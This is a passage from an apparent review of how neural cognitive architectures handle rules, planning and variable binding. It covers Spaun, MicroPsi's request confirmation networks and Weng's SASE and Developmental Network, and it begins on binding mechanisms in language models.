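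The first part of the reply is weaker than it sounds because the network would be learning functions that somebody had already specified, as in the experiments on learning to bind. The point about continued learning is fair, though one task with three choices is a small test of it. The Spaun paper also acknowledges the model's limits. Spaun can't learn a completely new task, can't move its eye, and deals almost entirely with the digits from 0 to 9. Spaun also explains little about how such a system develops from birth.

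### Following instructions

A year after Spaun, *General Instruction Following in a Large-Scale Biologically Plausible Brain Model* (Choo and Eliasmith, 2013) addressed one of these limits. Its network of 318,870 neurons stores commands as a pattern of activity. For example, it can memorise commands to press one button when it sees a 1 and another when it sees a 2. Fixed connections to the basal ganglia and thalamus detect when a stored command applies and carry it out. The model took 77 milliseconds longer when it had to choose between two responses than when there was only one.

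In the original Spaun, a new task required new connections, much as a new rule does in SHRUTI. In the instruction-following network, the modellers build a single general mechanism for applying rules, and the rules themselves can change as quickly as a list in working memory. This partly answers McCarthy's complaint that a network can't use a fact as soon as somebody states it. The network's vocabulary must still include the parts of the command, such as the digits and the buttons.

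*Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) added instruction following to a rebuilt version of Spaun with about 6.6 million neurons and 12 tasks. The new model was more accurate than the original on lists and on both pattern tasks. It could also process 256-by-256-pixel colour images and adapt its arm movements when an unknown force acted on the arm. In *How to build a brain*, a talk on the enlarged model, Eliasmith said that it had 20 billion connections and could sort images into more than 1,000 categories.

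### Work from 2025 and 2026

Of the University of Waterloo group's more recent work, *A Biologically Plausible Model of Mental Multiplication* (2026), by Isaac Joffe and Eliasmith, is closest to Spaun. It presents a spiking network that multiplies small numbers by repeated addition and by rules, as people do. The network reproduces the performance of children and adults, including their greater difficulty with larger numbers. In another 2026 model, by Lea Steffen and colleagues, the basal ganglia circuit switches a simulated humanoid robot between walking and using its arm.

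Joffe and Eliasmith have also applied the vectors to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), a benchmark of puzzles with coloured grids. A system is given a few pairs of grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. This is a harder version of what Spaun does with digits, because the system isn't told which features matter. Joffe's *Abstract Reasoning with Vector Symbolic Algebras* (2026) describes two solvers that search for a short program to fit the examples. One uses vectors to represent the objects in the grids, and the other uses them to represent the programs.

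| | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Solver with vectors for objects | 10.8% | 3.0% |
| Solver with vectors for programs | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Both combined | 21.0% | 6.3% |

The solver that represents objects did much better on an easier benchmark of one-dimensional puzzles, scoring 83.1%, higher than GPT-4, an early large language model. The solver that represents programs needed 235 times less search than brute force. But both solvers build their programs from operations that Joffe chose, and the low scores on the main benchmark suggest that reasoning with vectors isn't enough by itself to find the right rule.

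The group has also put semantic pointers inside language models. In *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025), Varun Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained an encoder to turn a language model's internal activity into structured vectors. A symbolic algorithm computes the answer from these vectors, and a decoder feeds the result back into the language model. On a set of mathematical problems, the system solved 15.4 times more than the comparison methods, which were written reasoning steps and a common form of fine-tuning. In a 2026 follow-up, a more powerful encoder raised average accuracy on arithmetic from 53.6% to 93.1%. The encoder learns to recognise the numbers and the operation in a problem, and the algorithm applies the rules of arithmetic.

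## MicroPsi: scripts and plans in networks with typed links

MicroPsi is a cognitive architecture for agents that must find ways to satisfy their needs. It holds what the agent perceives, remembers and can do in a single network, whereas the Tower of Hanoi model keeps its rules and goals in separate groups of neurons. Each link in MicroPsi's network has a type that specifies how two things are related, for example that buying a book comes before giving it away. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach began developing MicroPsi in 2003 from the Psi theory of the psychologist Dietrich Dörner.

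### Drives and remembered situations

According to Bach, Bauer and Vuine's (2007) summary of the Psi theory, a *MicroPsi* agent has a fixed set of demands, such as food, water, avoiding damage, acceptance by others and reducing uncertainty. Each demand has a target value, and the further the current value is from the target, the stronger the urge. An urge and a situation that would satisfy it form a motive. Several motives can be active at once, but only one guides the agent's behaviour. Which one depends on the strength of the urge and the chance of success.

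The agent keeps a model of its current situation and gradually transfers it to a long-term record called protocol memory. The smallest unit of a plan is a triplet of a condition, an action and an expected outcome. In the John and Mary example, one triplet might be "the book is in the shop; buy it; John owns the book". Because the outcome is a new description of the situation, it can leave out facts that the action has made false, which SHRUTI's rules cannot do. But these descriptions are partial, so a planner also has to work out which unmentioned facts remain true.

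### Four directions for activation

Four link types do most of the work:

| Link | Leads from | To |
|---|---|---|
| sub | A whole | One of its parts |
| sur | A part | The whole |
| por | A step | Its successor |
| ret | A step | Its predecessor |

Concept nodes have further link types for relations such as "is a kind of". Links come in pairs, so if a por link leads from "buy the book" to "hand it over", a ret link leads back.

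*MicroPsi 2* (Bach, 2012) defines how activation spreads. A node adds up its incoming activation and passes the result to its gates, one for each type of outgoing link. A gate normally blocks activation below a threshold and otherwise multiplies it by a factor called the activator, which applies to every link of that type in a region of the network. Suppose "buy the book" has an activation of 0.8 and its por link has a weight of 0.5. If the activator is 1 for por and 0 for sub, "hand it over" receives 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4, while the parts of buying, such as paying, receive nothing. With the opposite settings, activation would flow to the parts and not to the next step, so the same network can support different operations.

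At the bottom of the hierarchy, sensor nodes receive values from the environment and actor nodes send values to it. Objects and actions can therefore have the same kind of representation. To recognise a face, for example, an agent could look at one point, check for an eye, move its gaze and check for a mouth. Perception works this way in Dörner's theory, where features activate the hypotheses they fit and the agent then tests each hypothesis by looking for the other features it predicts.

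Earlier versions of MicroPsi needed a central program to carry out these tests and to backtrack when one failed. Bach and Herger (2015), in *Request confirmation networks for neuro-symbolic script execution*, replaced that program with a network whose units control the order of execution. In Spaun, by contrast, every choice of rule goes through the basal ganglia.

### Request confirmation networks

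A request confirmation network (ReCoN) consists of script nodes and terminal nodes. A script node stands for something to test or do and has at least one child. Terminal nodes take measurements or perform actions. If a node's children are linked by por and ret, they run in sequence. Otherwise they are alternatives that run in parallel, and the parent succeeds if any one of them does.

No unit has access to the whole script. Each script node is in one of eight states and sends messages that depend only on its state:

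| State | To successor (por) | To predecessor (ret) | To children (sub) | To parent (sur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | – | – | – | – |
| Requested | inhibit request | inhibit confirm | – | wait |
| Active | inhibit request | inhibit confirm | request | wait |
| Suppressed | inhibit request | inhibit confirm | – | – |
| Waiting | inhibit request | inhibit confirm | request | wait |
| True | – | inhibit confirm | – | – |
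| Confirmed | – | inhibit confirm | – | confirm |
| Failed | inhibit request | inhibit confirm | – | – |

"Inhibit request" prevents the next step from starting too early. "Inhibit confirm" prevents any step except the last from signaling to the parent that the whole sequence has succeeded.

The messages that a unit receives determine its next state:

| Current state | Messages received | Next state |
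|---|---|---|
| Inactive | request | Requested |
| Requested or suppressed | request and inhibit request | Suppressed |
| Requested or suppressed | request without inhibit request | Active |
| Active | request, and wait from a child | Waiting |
| Waiting | request, confirm and inhibit confirm | True |
| Waiting | request and confirm, without inhibit confirm | Confirmed |
| Waiting | request, but neither wait nor confirm | Failed |
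| Any | no request | Inactive |

A unit that is true, confirmed or failed stays in that state until its request ends. At any point, therefore, removing the request from the top node, or root, stops the whole script.

### A script with two steps

Suppose John's script for giving Mary a book has two steps, buying it and handing it over. Each step has one terminal node, which sends "wait" while its action is under way. If both actions succeed, the states change as follows:

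| Event | Root | Buy it | Hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The root requests both steps | Active | Requested | Requested |
| Buying inhibits handing over | Waiting | Active | Suppressed |
| The purchase is under way | Waiting | Waiting | Suppressed |
| The purchase succeeds | Waiting | True | Suppressed |
| The inhibition ends | Waiting | True | Active |
| The handover is under way | Waiting | True | Waiting |
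| The handover succeeds | Waiting | True | Confirmed |
| The root receives "confirm" | Confirmed | True | Confirmed |

If the shop has sold out, the script ends earlier:

| Event | Root | Buy it | Hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchase is under way | Waiting | Waiting | Suppressed |
| The purchase fails | Waiting | Failed | Suppressed |
| The root receives neither "wait" nor "confirm" | Failed | Failed | Suppressed |

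A failed unit continues to send "inhibit request", so John never tries to hand over a book he doesn't have.

These rules leave a small gap in timing. Just after the purchase succeeds, the first step has stopped sending "wait" and the second hasn't started, so the root receives nothing from either, just as it does when the purchase fails. If all units updated at the same moment, the root would fail halfway through a successful script. A short delay before failure would prevent this. Bach and Herger mention that their code includes time-based failing, but their published formulas omit it.

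The rules also suit perception better than action. An agent can safely check two alternative signs of a face at once, but if John's script lists buying and borrowing as alternatives, the network will start both. If the handover fails after the purchase has succeeded, the rules provide no way to undo the purchase or find another way to get the book to Mary. The network reports failure, and some other process has to decide what to do next.

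Bach and Herger also show that ten simple threshold neurons can implement a script node. In this version, any signal over a negative connection silences a neuron completely, and extra neurons delay some signals so that inhibition arrives in time. MicroPsi itself replaces the ten neurons with one node, whose state is determined by a few arithmetic rules. Confirmations here can be numbers between 0 and 1, which a parent combines using the weights of its sur links, so a script can weigh uncertain evidence while it runs.

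### Recognising places in Minecraft

To demonstrate the method, Bach and Herger built an agent that moves between fixed locations in the video game Minecraft and learns to recognise them. The agent sees only a patch of 16 by 16 points at a time and has to move this patch around its field of view. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a compressed version, learned visual features from these patches without labels.

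Each element of a recognition script moves the gaze to a certain point and then checks for a certain feature. At a new location, the agent first tests its existing scripts. If they all fail, it scans the scene and builds a new script from the features whose activation exceeds 0.8. The agent eventually had a script for every location and recognised them all without building new scripts.

The agent therefore assembled its own scripts from learned features, whereas designers wrote all of SHRUTI's rules. But Bach and Herger supplied the template for each element and the procedure for combining them. They don't report how many locations there were, how often the agent made mistakes or how another method would have performed. They were still working on recognising a scene from a different viewpoint, so the result may show only that the agent could identify views it had already stored. They describe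 ReCoNs as a way of representing knowledge, not a new way of learning, and say this limits quantitative evaluation.

*Request Confirmation Networks in MicroPsi 2* (Bach and Gallagher, 2018) describes a later demonstration that calculates the value of handwritten arithmetic expressions. A trained network classifies each digit and operator, and an ordinary program uses the results to construct a ReCoN. When the root receives a request, the terminal nodes perform the arithmetic one step at a time by calling conventional code. The ReCoN only controls the order of the steps, which the program that built it had already fixed. The paper's message table differs from the original in one entry, which has a true unit send "confirm" to its parent. Taken literally, this would let John's script succeed as soon as he had bought the book.

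### How the Psi theory finds a plan

In the theory, an agent with no immediate response to a problem first looks for a routine it has already learned. If none works, it tries to construct a plan, and if that fails, it explores or turns to a different motive.

Routines come from protocol memory. *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes how a drop in an urge produces a pleasure signal. This signal strengthens the link between the urge and the situation that satisfied it, as well as the chain of remembered situations that led there. If a thirsty agent once crossed a field, followed a path and drank from a well, it can follow the same chain the next time it is thirsty. Bach calls the situations leading up to a goal a plan, but the agent can follow this stored sequence without comparing possible futures.

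To construct a plan, the agent has to find a path from its current situation to the goal by joining triplets that it may never have used together. One method is means-end analysis, in which the agent looks for an action that would remove a difference between its current situation and the goal. It then treats the conditions for that action as new goals and repeats the process until it reaches an action whose conditions already hold. For example, John reasons back from Mary owning the book to buying it in the shop.

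The agent's emotional state affects this search. In the Psi theory, emotions are partly settings that control how the agent thinks. One of these settings, the resolution level, determines how widely and deeply activation spreads during planning. An agent under pressure might therefore consider fewer steps and miss a plan it would have found when calm.

### Evidence that MicroPsi plans

Kotseruba and Tsotsos list MicroPsi among the architectures that demonstrate planning. However, an early MicroPsi Project web page lists planning first among its future enhancements. By 2007, Bach and colleagues wrote that their agents included means-end analysis, so the project seems to have added a planner by then. But that paper's experiments are about classifying shapes. The system compared 400 examples from eight categories with stored prototypes, which it had converted into networks using KBANN's method.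 It was less accurate than an exhaustive comparison and more accurate than the other methods. The paper contains no planning problem, no plan produced by an agent and no success rate for planning.

Later publications add little. Bach's 2012 paper describes agents that combine learning with planning, but calls the rewritten software "still fragmentary". It also mentions planning modules as an example of what a native module, a node that runs ordinary Python code, can contain. Such a planner would be a conventional program inside a single node, started by activation from the network, so it would not be evidence that spreading activation can construct a plan. Bach's slides list "simple planning" and "execution of hierarchical plans" as separate abilities, but give no results for either. Bach and Herger proposed ReCoNs partly to make planning easier, and report that their Minecraft agent also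 used its representations for basic policy learning (learning what to do in each situation). They don't test this or describe a search for new plans.

These publications support a narrower claim than the survey's. MicroPsi's networks can execute a plan with several levels, stop when a step fails and keep later steps from starting early. Its makers say it can also construct simple plans, but they give no measurements to judge this by. The evidence from the Tower of Hanoi model is considerably stronger, because Stewart and Eliasmith describe the planning rules and compare the model's timing with people's.

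### ReCoNs in 2025 and 2026

*Hector* (Paulander, 2026) used a ReCoN to play simple chess endgames. In the main test, the network played a king and a pawn against a king that moved at random. It trained on 8,000 games, over eight stages of increasing difficulty, and won 97.0% of games in a late stage. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, won 26.3% after about 2,900 games and 35.9% after about 11,700.

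The difference is large, but it may not come from the ReCoN. Paulander trained the PPO network only on positions from the late stage, without the easier stages, and reports single runs with no measure of variation. Games in this test also ended when the pawn reached the last row and became a queen, so a player didn't have to deliver checkmate.

A separate test used a network with one part for promoting the pawn and another for giving checkmate with the new queen. Control always passed from the first part to the second within one move of the promotion. No outside program made the switch, and an observer could follow it in the activity of the nodes. But whether there is a pawn or a queen is visible on the board, so the network didn't have to anticipate anything. Hector takes its move from whichever part is most active and doesn't look ahead, so it provides evidence about coordinating strategies,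 not about planning.

*ReCoN Platform*, by the developer xcellect, is an open-source version of Bach and Herger's network with agents for ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the coloured-grid puzzles. A trained image network estimates where a click would be useful, and the ReCoN controls the order of the steps. The developer reports that one agent solved many levels better than the winning entries, but gives no scores. Sanyal's *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* adds a feedback loop that makes sensory signals persist, in order to study proposed indicators of machine consciousness.

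Other researchers are more interested in MicroPsi's drives. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes MicroPsi as the architecture with the most detailed account of where goals come from, and adopts its idea that needs act at the same time, each with its own weight. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) also cites the Psi theory and MicroPsi on motivation.

### Are the link types symbols?

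Bach and Herger call MicroPsi neuro-symbolic because it uses the same kind of network for perception and for reasoning. Many hybrid architectures have a neural layer for perception and a separate symbolic layer for planning. Bach and Herger believe that symbolic and distributed representations lie on a continuum, and that a symbolic representation is a distributed one whose weights are close to discrete values. A designer can start with a rule written as links with discrete weights, as in KBANN, and let training make the weights more graded.

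This describes the weights well, but not the link types. A weight can change gradually from 1 to 0.9, but no type lies halfway between "successor" and "part". The types work like a small grammar. Any two steps joined by por and ret run in order, whether they involve books or chess pieces, because the rules depend only on the link type. In this respect, MicroPsi performs symbolic operations, using a grammar its designers supplied.

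Changing a por link to a sub link in MicroPsi would turn the next step of a script into a part of the current one, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that a network's labels are only for the reader doesn't apply to MicroPsi's links. An ordinary network can also implement these link types. In the version with ten neurons per unit, a por link is a connection between a particular neuron in one unit and a particular neuron in the next. Training could in principle produce this arrangement, but Bach and Herger wired theirs by hand.

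The grammar has no variables, so John's script is about one book and one recipient, and the four link types provide no way to replace Mary with Tom. A parent can pass numbers to its children along with a request, which might be enough to specify where to look or how far to move, but Bach and Herger don't use this to bind a person to a role. Even using one piece of a script in two places is difficult, because a unit can be in only one state at a time. If John has to buy a book and then a card, a single "buy" unit can't be true for the book while it is waiting for the card. SHRUTI has the same difficulty with two facts about one predicate, and solves it with extra copies. Bach and Gallagher propose additional states that would control access to a shared piece, but leave these states and methods for learning scripts to future work.

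## SASE: learning state transitions from sensing and acting

MicroPsi's designers chose its link types and what each one does. Juyang Weng, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, instead wants a machine whose designer assigns no meanings to its internal parts. His SASE (self-aware and self-effecting) agent has to develop its own internal representations from what it senses and does, as he believes a child's brain does.

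The usual textbook agent senses the world and acts on it. Weng and Zhang, in *Developmental Robots* (2002), define a SASE agent as one that also has internal sensors, which sense some of its own processing, and internal effectors, which change that processing. Their main example of an internal action is attention, since people can shift it without any visible movement. Another is rehearsal, in which the agent tries out an action internally before releasing it to the motors. They expect rehearsal to help with planning. Some processing remains out of reach of the internal sensors. For instance, people can't sense why a visual illusion fools them.

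### Programming a robot without knowing its task

Weng and Zhang describe the usual way of building an agent as a function of two things:

A = H(E, T)

The human designer H knows the conditions E in which the agent A will operate, such as on land or under the sea, and the task T. In their approach, the designer knows only the conditions:

A(0) = H(E)

Here A(0) is the robot when it is first switched on. The designer can give it a suitable body and a general learning procedure, called a developmental program, but can't prepare it for a particular task. From then on, teachers can move the robot's limbs, speak to it or press its "good" and "bad" buttons, but they can't directly change its internal workings. *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence* contrasts this with the "open skull" approach of traditional machine learning, including many neural networks.

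This rules out ordinary symbols. A designer might represent an apple as (weight, colour), with a fixed place for each attribute, but can't choose those places without knowing whether the robot will ever see an apple. Weng and Zhang instead use vectors of sensor readings, motor signals and functions of these.

Weng (2012), in *Symbolic Models and Emergent Models*, suggests two ways to relate symbolic and emergent representations. One is to sort models by definition. A year earlier he had counted every partly handcrafted model as symbolic, which would include SHRUTI and most of the designs that Kotseruba and Tsotsos call hybrid. The other is to treat symbols as an outside observer's description of behaviour. Someone watching a child might write "recognises a kitten", although nothing in the child's brain carries that label. On this view, a symbolic machine can describe what a network does without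 being part of it.

### Sensory, internal and motor areas

*Why Have We Passed “Neural Networks Do Not Abstract Well”?* (Weng, 2011) describes Weng's later Developmental Network, which has three areas. The sensory area X receives images or other input, the motor area Z drives the muscles, and the internal area Y connects to both. Y also receives the pattern in Z as input, whether the network produced it or a teacher imposed it, much as an adult guides a child's hand. The teacher can set X and Z directly, but not Y.

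Each internal unit stores one sensory pattern and one motor pattern. At every update, it compares them with the current ones:

match = ½ (cosine for the sensory patterns + cosine for the motor patterns)

The cosine is 1 for two patterns pointing in the same direction and 0 for two that have nothing in common. In the simplest version, the unit with the best match outputs 1 and all the others output 0. If the best match is below 0.9999, the network creates a new unit that stores the current patterns.

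The unit that fires then adjusts its weights v towards the current input p:

new v = ((n − 1) / n) × old v + (1 / n) × p

Here n is the number of times the unit has fired, including this time, so its weights are the average of all the inputs that made it fire. This is a form of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. The losing units keep their weights, so learning a new case doesn't overwrite old ones as long as the network can add units.

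### An automaton with three states

Weng's network imitates a finite automaton (also called a finite-state machine) by using the pattern in its motor area as the state. This pattern feeds back into Y, so the network's last action helps determine its next one.

His example is an automaton that treats "young cat" and "kitten" as equivalent. A smaller version has three states, "start", "young" and "kitten", and three input words. Suppose the motor patterns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the words have three similar codes in X. The complete network needs nine internal units:

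| Internal unit | Stored state | Stored word | State it switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | "young" | young |
| 2 | start | "cat" | start |
| 3 | start | "kitten" | kitten |
| 4 | young | "young" | young |
| 5 | young | "cat" | kitten |
| 6 | young | "kitten" | kitten |
| 7 | kitten | "young" | young |
| 8 | kitten | "cat" | start |
| 9 | kitten | "kitten" | kitten |

The network learns the fifth row as follows:

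1. The motor area holds (0, 1, 0) for "young", and the teacher presents "cat".
2. No existing unit matches both patterns, so the network creates unit 5 and stores them in it.
3. At the next update, the teacher imposes (0, 0, 1) on the motor area. Unit 5 and the third motor neuron are active together, so the link between them grows.

The next time "cat" follows "young", unit 5 has a match of 1. Units that share only the state or only the word have a match of ½, and the rest have 0. Only unit 5 fires, and it switches on "kitten".

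If the teacher has shown each transition once, the third motor neuron has a weight of ¼ from each of units 3, 5, 6 and 9, because each unit was active in a quarter of the cases in which the neuron fired. These small weights are enough to select the right motor neuron because only one internal unit fires at a time.

Each internal unit acts as an "and" of a state and an input, and each motor neuron acts as an "or" of the transitions that lead to it. Bader and Hitzler's finite-state machine, built from McCulloch and Pitts's threshold units, has the same structure. In 1995 Paolo Frasconi and colleagues also used a layer of "and" units followed by a layer of "or" units. Weng (2015) points out in *Brains as Naturally Emerging Turing Machines* that Frasconi's group calculated all the weights from a complete description of the automaton. Weng's network instead learns its weights one transition at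 a time.

### What the theorems guarantee

*Three theorems* (Weng, 2011) presented three results about this network, which concern a brain without motivation or emotions. *Brain as an Emergent Finite Automaton* (2015) is the journal version.

The first theorem is that the network can learn any finite automaton without error. The network needs only one demonstration of each transition and learns each one in two updates. The number of internal units equals the number of transitions. This result holds if the teacher supplies the correct motor pattern for every new transition, these patterns consist of 0s and 1s, and the network can always add another unit.

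After nine demonstrations, the example network therefore responds correctly to all 59,049 possible sequences of ten words, and to longer ones. The sequences can be new, but every transition in them must have been demonstrated. If the teacher had never demonstrated "cat" in the state "kitten", unit 8 wouldn't exist. If the network could still add units, it would create one for this case and need the teacher to supply the next state. If its learning were frozen, units 2, 5, 7 and 9 would tie with a match of ½. These units lead to three different states, and the network has no way to select the right one.

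Under the second theorem, a network that stops learning after it has mastered the automaton responds to new images with the maximum-likelihood answer, the one its experience makes most probable. If "cat" has the code (0, 1, 0) and the network sees a slightly different image, (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), in the state "young", unit 5 still wins with a match of 0.994, compared with 0.555 for the next best unit. This works because similar images usually require the same response. The answer is optimal only among those that the same experience could support, so it can still be wrong.

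The third theorem covers a network that has run out of new units but continues to adjust the old ones. Weng proves that its responses are again optimal in this sense, given its limited number of units and all its experience so far.

### From finite automata to Turing machines

A Turing machine has a finite set of states and an unlimited tape. At each step, it reads a symbol and then changes its state, writes a symbol and moves along the tape. Weng combines these three outcomes into a single larger state:

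(next state, symbol to write, direction to move)

The machine's controller then maps one of these larger states and an input symbol to another larger state. This makes it a finite automaton, so the first theorem implies that the network can learn it. The outside world serves as the tape. With a pencil and paper, a network with finite memory could check brackets nested to any depth, much as a transformer can compute more than a single pass allows by writing down intermediate results. In practice, the network would also have to read and write every symbol reliably.

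A teacher still has to demonstrate every transition of the controller. *A Model for Auto-Programming for General Purposes* (Weng, 2018) extends the argument to universal Turing machines, which read a program from the tape and carry it out. Once the network has learned the finite controller of one universal machine, it can run programs that nobody has demonstrated, as long as someone writes them down for it. The paper shows in theory what such a network could learn, but doesn't report one that has learned to program itself.

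### Reasoning or a table of transitions?

Weng argues that the network does more than learn by rote. Once a teacher has shown it that "young cat" and "kitten" lead to the same state, the network can apply this fact in infinitely many sequences without being told how. If it has also learned what to do when "looks" follows "kitten", it can respond correctly to "young cat looks" the first time it receives the phrase.

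He is right that a list of memorised sentences couldn't do this. His further claim that no conventional database could, however large its memory, is true only of databases that store whole sequences. A short program that, for each word, looks up the next state in a table of nine transitions would give the same answers as the network.

The teacher, not the network, supplies the equivalence of "young cat" and "kitten", by imposing the same motor pattern after both. Weng criticises symbolic automata for relying on the human designer for their power of abstraction, but in the first theorem the network relies on the teacher for it. Teaching through the motor area achieves his aim of removing the need for a programmer who understands the task, but someone still has to know which situations are equivalent.

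Rules with variables are a greater problem. Weng divides the motor area into zones, each for one concept, with at most one active neuron per zone. Ten zones of four neurons each use only 40 neurons but can represent 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, states, because a zone can also be silent. With 100 people and 1,000 objects, a teacher could use separate zones for giver, recipient and object, with 1,200 neurons in total. But each internal unit stores a complete pattern, here a combination of giver, recipient and object, so the network would need 9.9 million internal units and as many demonstrations to learn exactly the rule that recipients own what they receive.

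Matching a new case to the nearest stored one doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the network has learned that Mary owns the book after John gives it to her, and Tom has never received anything. When John gives Tom the book, the unit for John, Mary and the book is among the best matches, because two of the three roles match. If that unit wins, the network outputs that Mary owns the book. SHRUTI uses two links for the whole rule, and they work for Tom as well as for Mary.

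The learning guarantee also doesn't cover the private thoughts that SASE was meant to include. The first theorem requires the correct state at every new transition. *Brain-Like Emergent Temporal Processing* (Weng, Luciw and Zhang, 2013) places the brain's states at its effector end, where a teacher can see and correct them directly. But Weng and Zhang had pointed out that a teacher can't directly guide an internal effector such as attention, which the robot has to learn to use through rewards or spoken instruction. The guarantee therefore covers an intermediate conclusion only if the network expresses it as a motor pattern.

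### Experiments with SAIL and Dav

Weng's group had tested the SASE approach on a robot years before these theorems. SAIL (Self-organizing, Autonomous, Incremental Learner) was about the size of a person, with wheels, one arm, two cameras and a microphone. Its program mapped the robot's internal state and current sensations to a new state and an action, which could be external or internal. Internal actions included choosing which sensory signals to process and changing the threshold for releasing a movement.

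To teach SAIL to navigate, a trainer pushed it along the corridors of a university building while it associated camera images with the movements of its wheels. It updated its decision about ten times a second. After four trips, the trainer let it drive by itself and pushed it only when necessary. After about ten trips, it could navigate the corridors reliably by vision alone.

SAIL also learned to obey 15 spoken commands. A trainer gave a command and then pressed a sensor that made the robot perform the right action, and later used the "good" and "bad" buttons instead. After 15 to 30 minutes with a particular trainer, SAIL typically responded correctly about 90% of the time. In a test on one floor of the building, its accuracy was between 87.5% and 92.8% for driving commands. It was 90% or 100% for arm commands and 100% for eye movements, with ten trials of each command. Once SAIL knew the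 driving and looking commands, the trainer could teach it to navigate by giving those commands instead of pushing it.

The experiment closest to planning combined several movements into one. Suppose that SAIL already knows two commands and the movements that follow them. The trainer says a new word and then gives both commands in order:

new word → command 1 → movement 1 → command 2 → movement 2

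SAIL has to learn the shorter sequence:

new word → movement 1 → movement 2

The trainer tests the new word without the two familiar commands, so SAIL can't wait for them. Instead, it stores with each situation a prediction of the sensations and actions that usually follow. During training, it passes these predictions back to earlier situations, until the new word alone brings up the prediction of the first movement. Weng and Zhang show four basic paths of the robot's gripper and three learned combinations, but they give no success rate.

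SAIL combined known movements without reprogramming, and it had to anticipate what would come next. But the trainer had chosen the movements and their order, so SAIL didn't have to find a sequence that would achieve a goal. The Embodied Intelligence Laboratory, Weng's group at Michigan State, lists a later article on this line of work, Zhang and Weng's "Task Transfer by a Developmental Robot" (2007). Ji's doctoral thesis there, *Cortex-Inspired Developmental Learning for Vision-Based Navigation, Attention and Recognition* (2009), combined rewards with direct teaching to develop both covert and overt behaviours for navigation.

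Dav was a humanoid successor with 43 degrees of freedom, or independently controlled movements. In 2002 Weng and Zhang described it as a platform still under development and reported no results from it. The laboratory's list includes two papers, from 2004 and 2005, on learning to avoid obstacles, which doesn't require symbolic reasoning or a plan.

These robots provide little evidence about what connection weights can do. SAIL stored its experience in a tree of clusters, which it searched for the case most like the current one. Weng and Zhang say that the nodes "remotely resemble" areas of the cortex, but they also list the tree's advantages over artificial neural networks, such as learning from a single example. The theorems apply to the later Developmental Network, not to the program that ran SAIL.

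### The survey's claim

Kotseruba and Tsotsos claim that SASE demonstrates symbolic reasoning and planning, apparently because it learns transitions between states. The theorems support a limited version of the claim about symbolic reasoning. A network can learn to apply any finite set of transitions exactly, but it cannot extend a rule to new individuals.

The most relevant experiments used versions of the Developmental Network called Where-What Networks, which Weng's group mainly tested on finding and recognising objects in cluttered scenes. Weng reports that one of these networks learned part of a natural language and could predict that Joe is male and human, or that a penguin is a bird and doesn't fly. These are simple inferences about categories, and he gives no accuracy figures for them.

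The evidence for planning is weaker. A planner needs information about what would follow from each step, which a table of transitions provides. But Weng's algorithm produces a single next state from the current one and doesn't compare alternative sequences. Rehearsal effectors could in principle make this comparison possible, but none of the SAIL experiments that Weng and Zhang describe tests them. In 2011 Weng wrote that "much future work is needed" on the network's autonomous thinking.

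The basic theory also leaves out motivation, so it doesn't explain why the network would prefer one outcome to another. Weng's group built other versions that seek pleasure and avoid pain, including one that learned to wander in the presence of a friend and an enemy. These versions have preferences, but an agent can learn to approach a friend and avoid an enemy without planning a sequence of actions.

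### Later claims and outside scrutiny

Weng's later claims go beyond automata. *Conscious Intelligence Requires Lifelong Autonomous Programming For General Purposes* (2020) presents the Developmental Network as a model of consciousness, and repeats the claim that with enough internal units it can learn any Turing machine immediately and without error. That result would not establish consciousness, because it concerns only state transitions. *Developmental Network Two, Its Optimality, and Emergent Turing Machines* (2022) extends the optimality theorem to a second version of the network, covering its entire learning process.

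In *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them*, Weng also argues that these networks avoid a common problem in machine learning, in which researchers train many networks and then select the best performers. He says they avoid it because they discover rules as they go, generating Turing machines that are optimal in the maximum-likelihood sense throughout the network's lifetime. In his 2015 paper, Weng pointed out that a new unit's first update completely replaces its initial weights, so random starting values affect which unit takes on a role but not what the network as a whole computes. According to his CV (Weng, 2025), updated in May of that year, he left his professorship in 2021 and heads the Brain-Mind Institute and GENISAMA, a company named after his term for the Turing machines that the network learns.

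The theorems and robot experiments come from Weng and his collaborators. Hao Ye of Fudan University read the proofs and found two gaps, which Weng says he has since filled. Readers can check the main idea of the first theorem, because the network stores each transition in its own unit. They will find it harder to judge how well the approach scales, because the 2015 paper omits detailed experimental results for lack of space.

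*A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Vernon, Metta and Sandini, 2007) characterises cognitive systems by behaviour that is adaptive, anticipatory and goal-directed. SAIL adapted to its trainers, and in the chaining experiment it anticipated the next movement. But the trainer set the goal of each chain, and SAIL never had to choose between two ways of reaching it.

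## Variable binding and inference learned by language models

SHRUTI and the Semantic Pointer Architecture can bind variables because their designers built in a mechanism for it. Language models are transformers that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their designers don't build in roles, phases or a binding operation, so any mechanism they have for binding variables must come from training.

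### Changing a network's activity

A correct answer doesn't show how a network reached it. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as which box an object is in, from the network's activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that activity, but the network may not use it.

Researchers therefore also change the activity and watch the output. In activation patching, they run a model on two texts and replace some of the activity in the first run with the matching activity from the second. They then check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. They can also switch off part of the network to find out whether it is needed. These experiments limit the problem of arbitrary encoding functions, because a mapping made up to fit a network's past behaviour is unlikely to predict the effect of an intervention.

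### Tags that link names to countries

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where Bob lives. They proposed that a model gives Alice and France one tag, and Bob and Thailand another. To answer the question, it looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. In their account, a tag is a vector that the model adds to the activity:

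activity for the k-th name = vector for the name + name tag k

activity for the k-th country = vector for the country + country tag k

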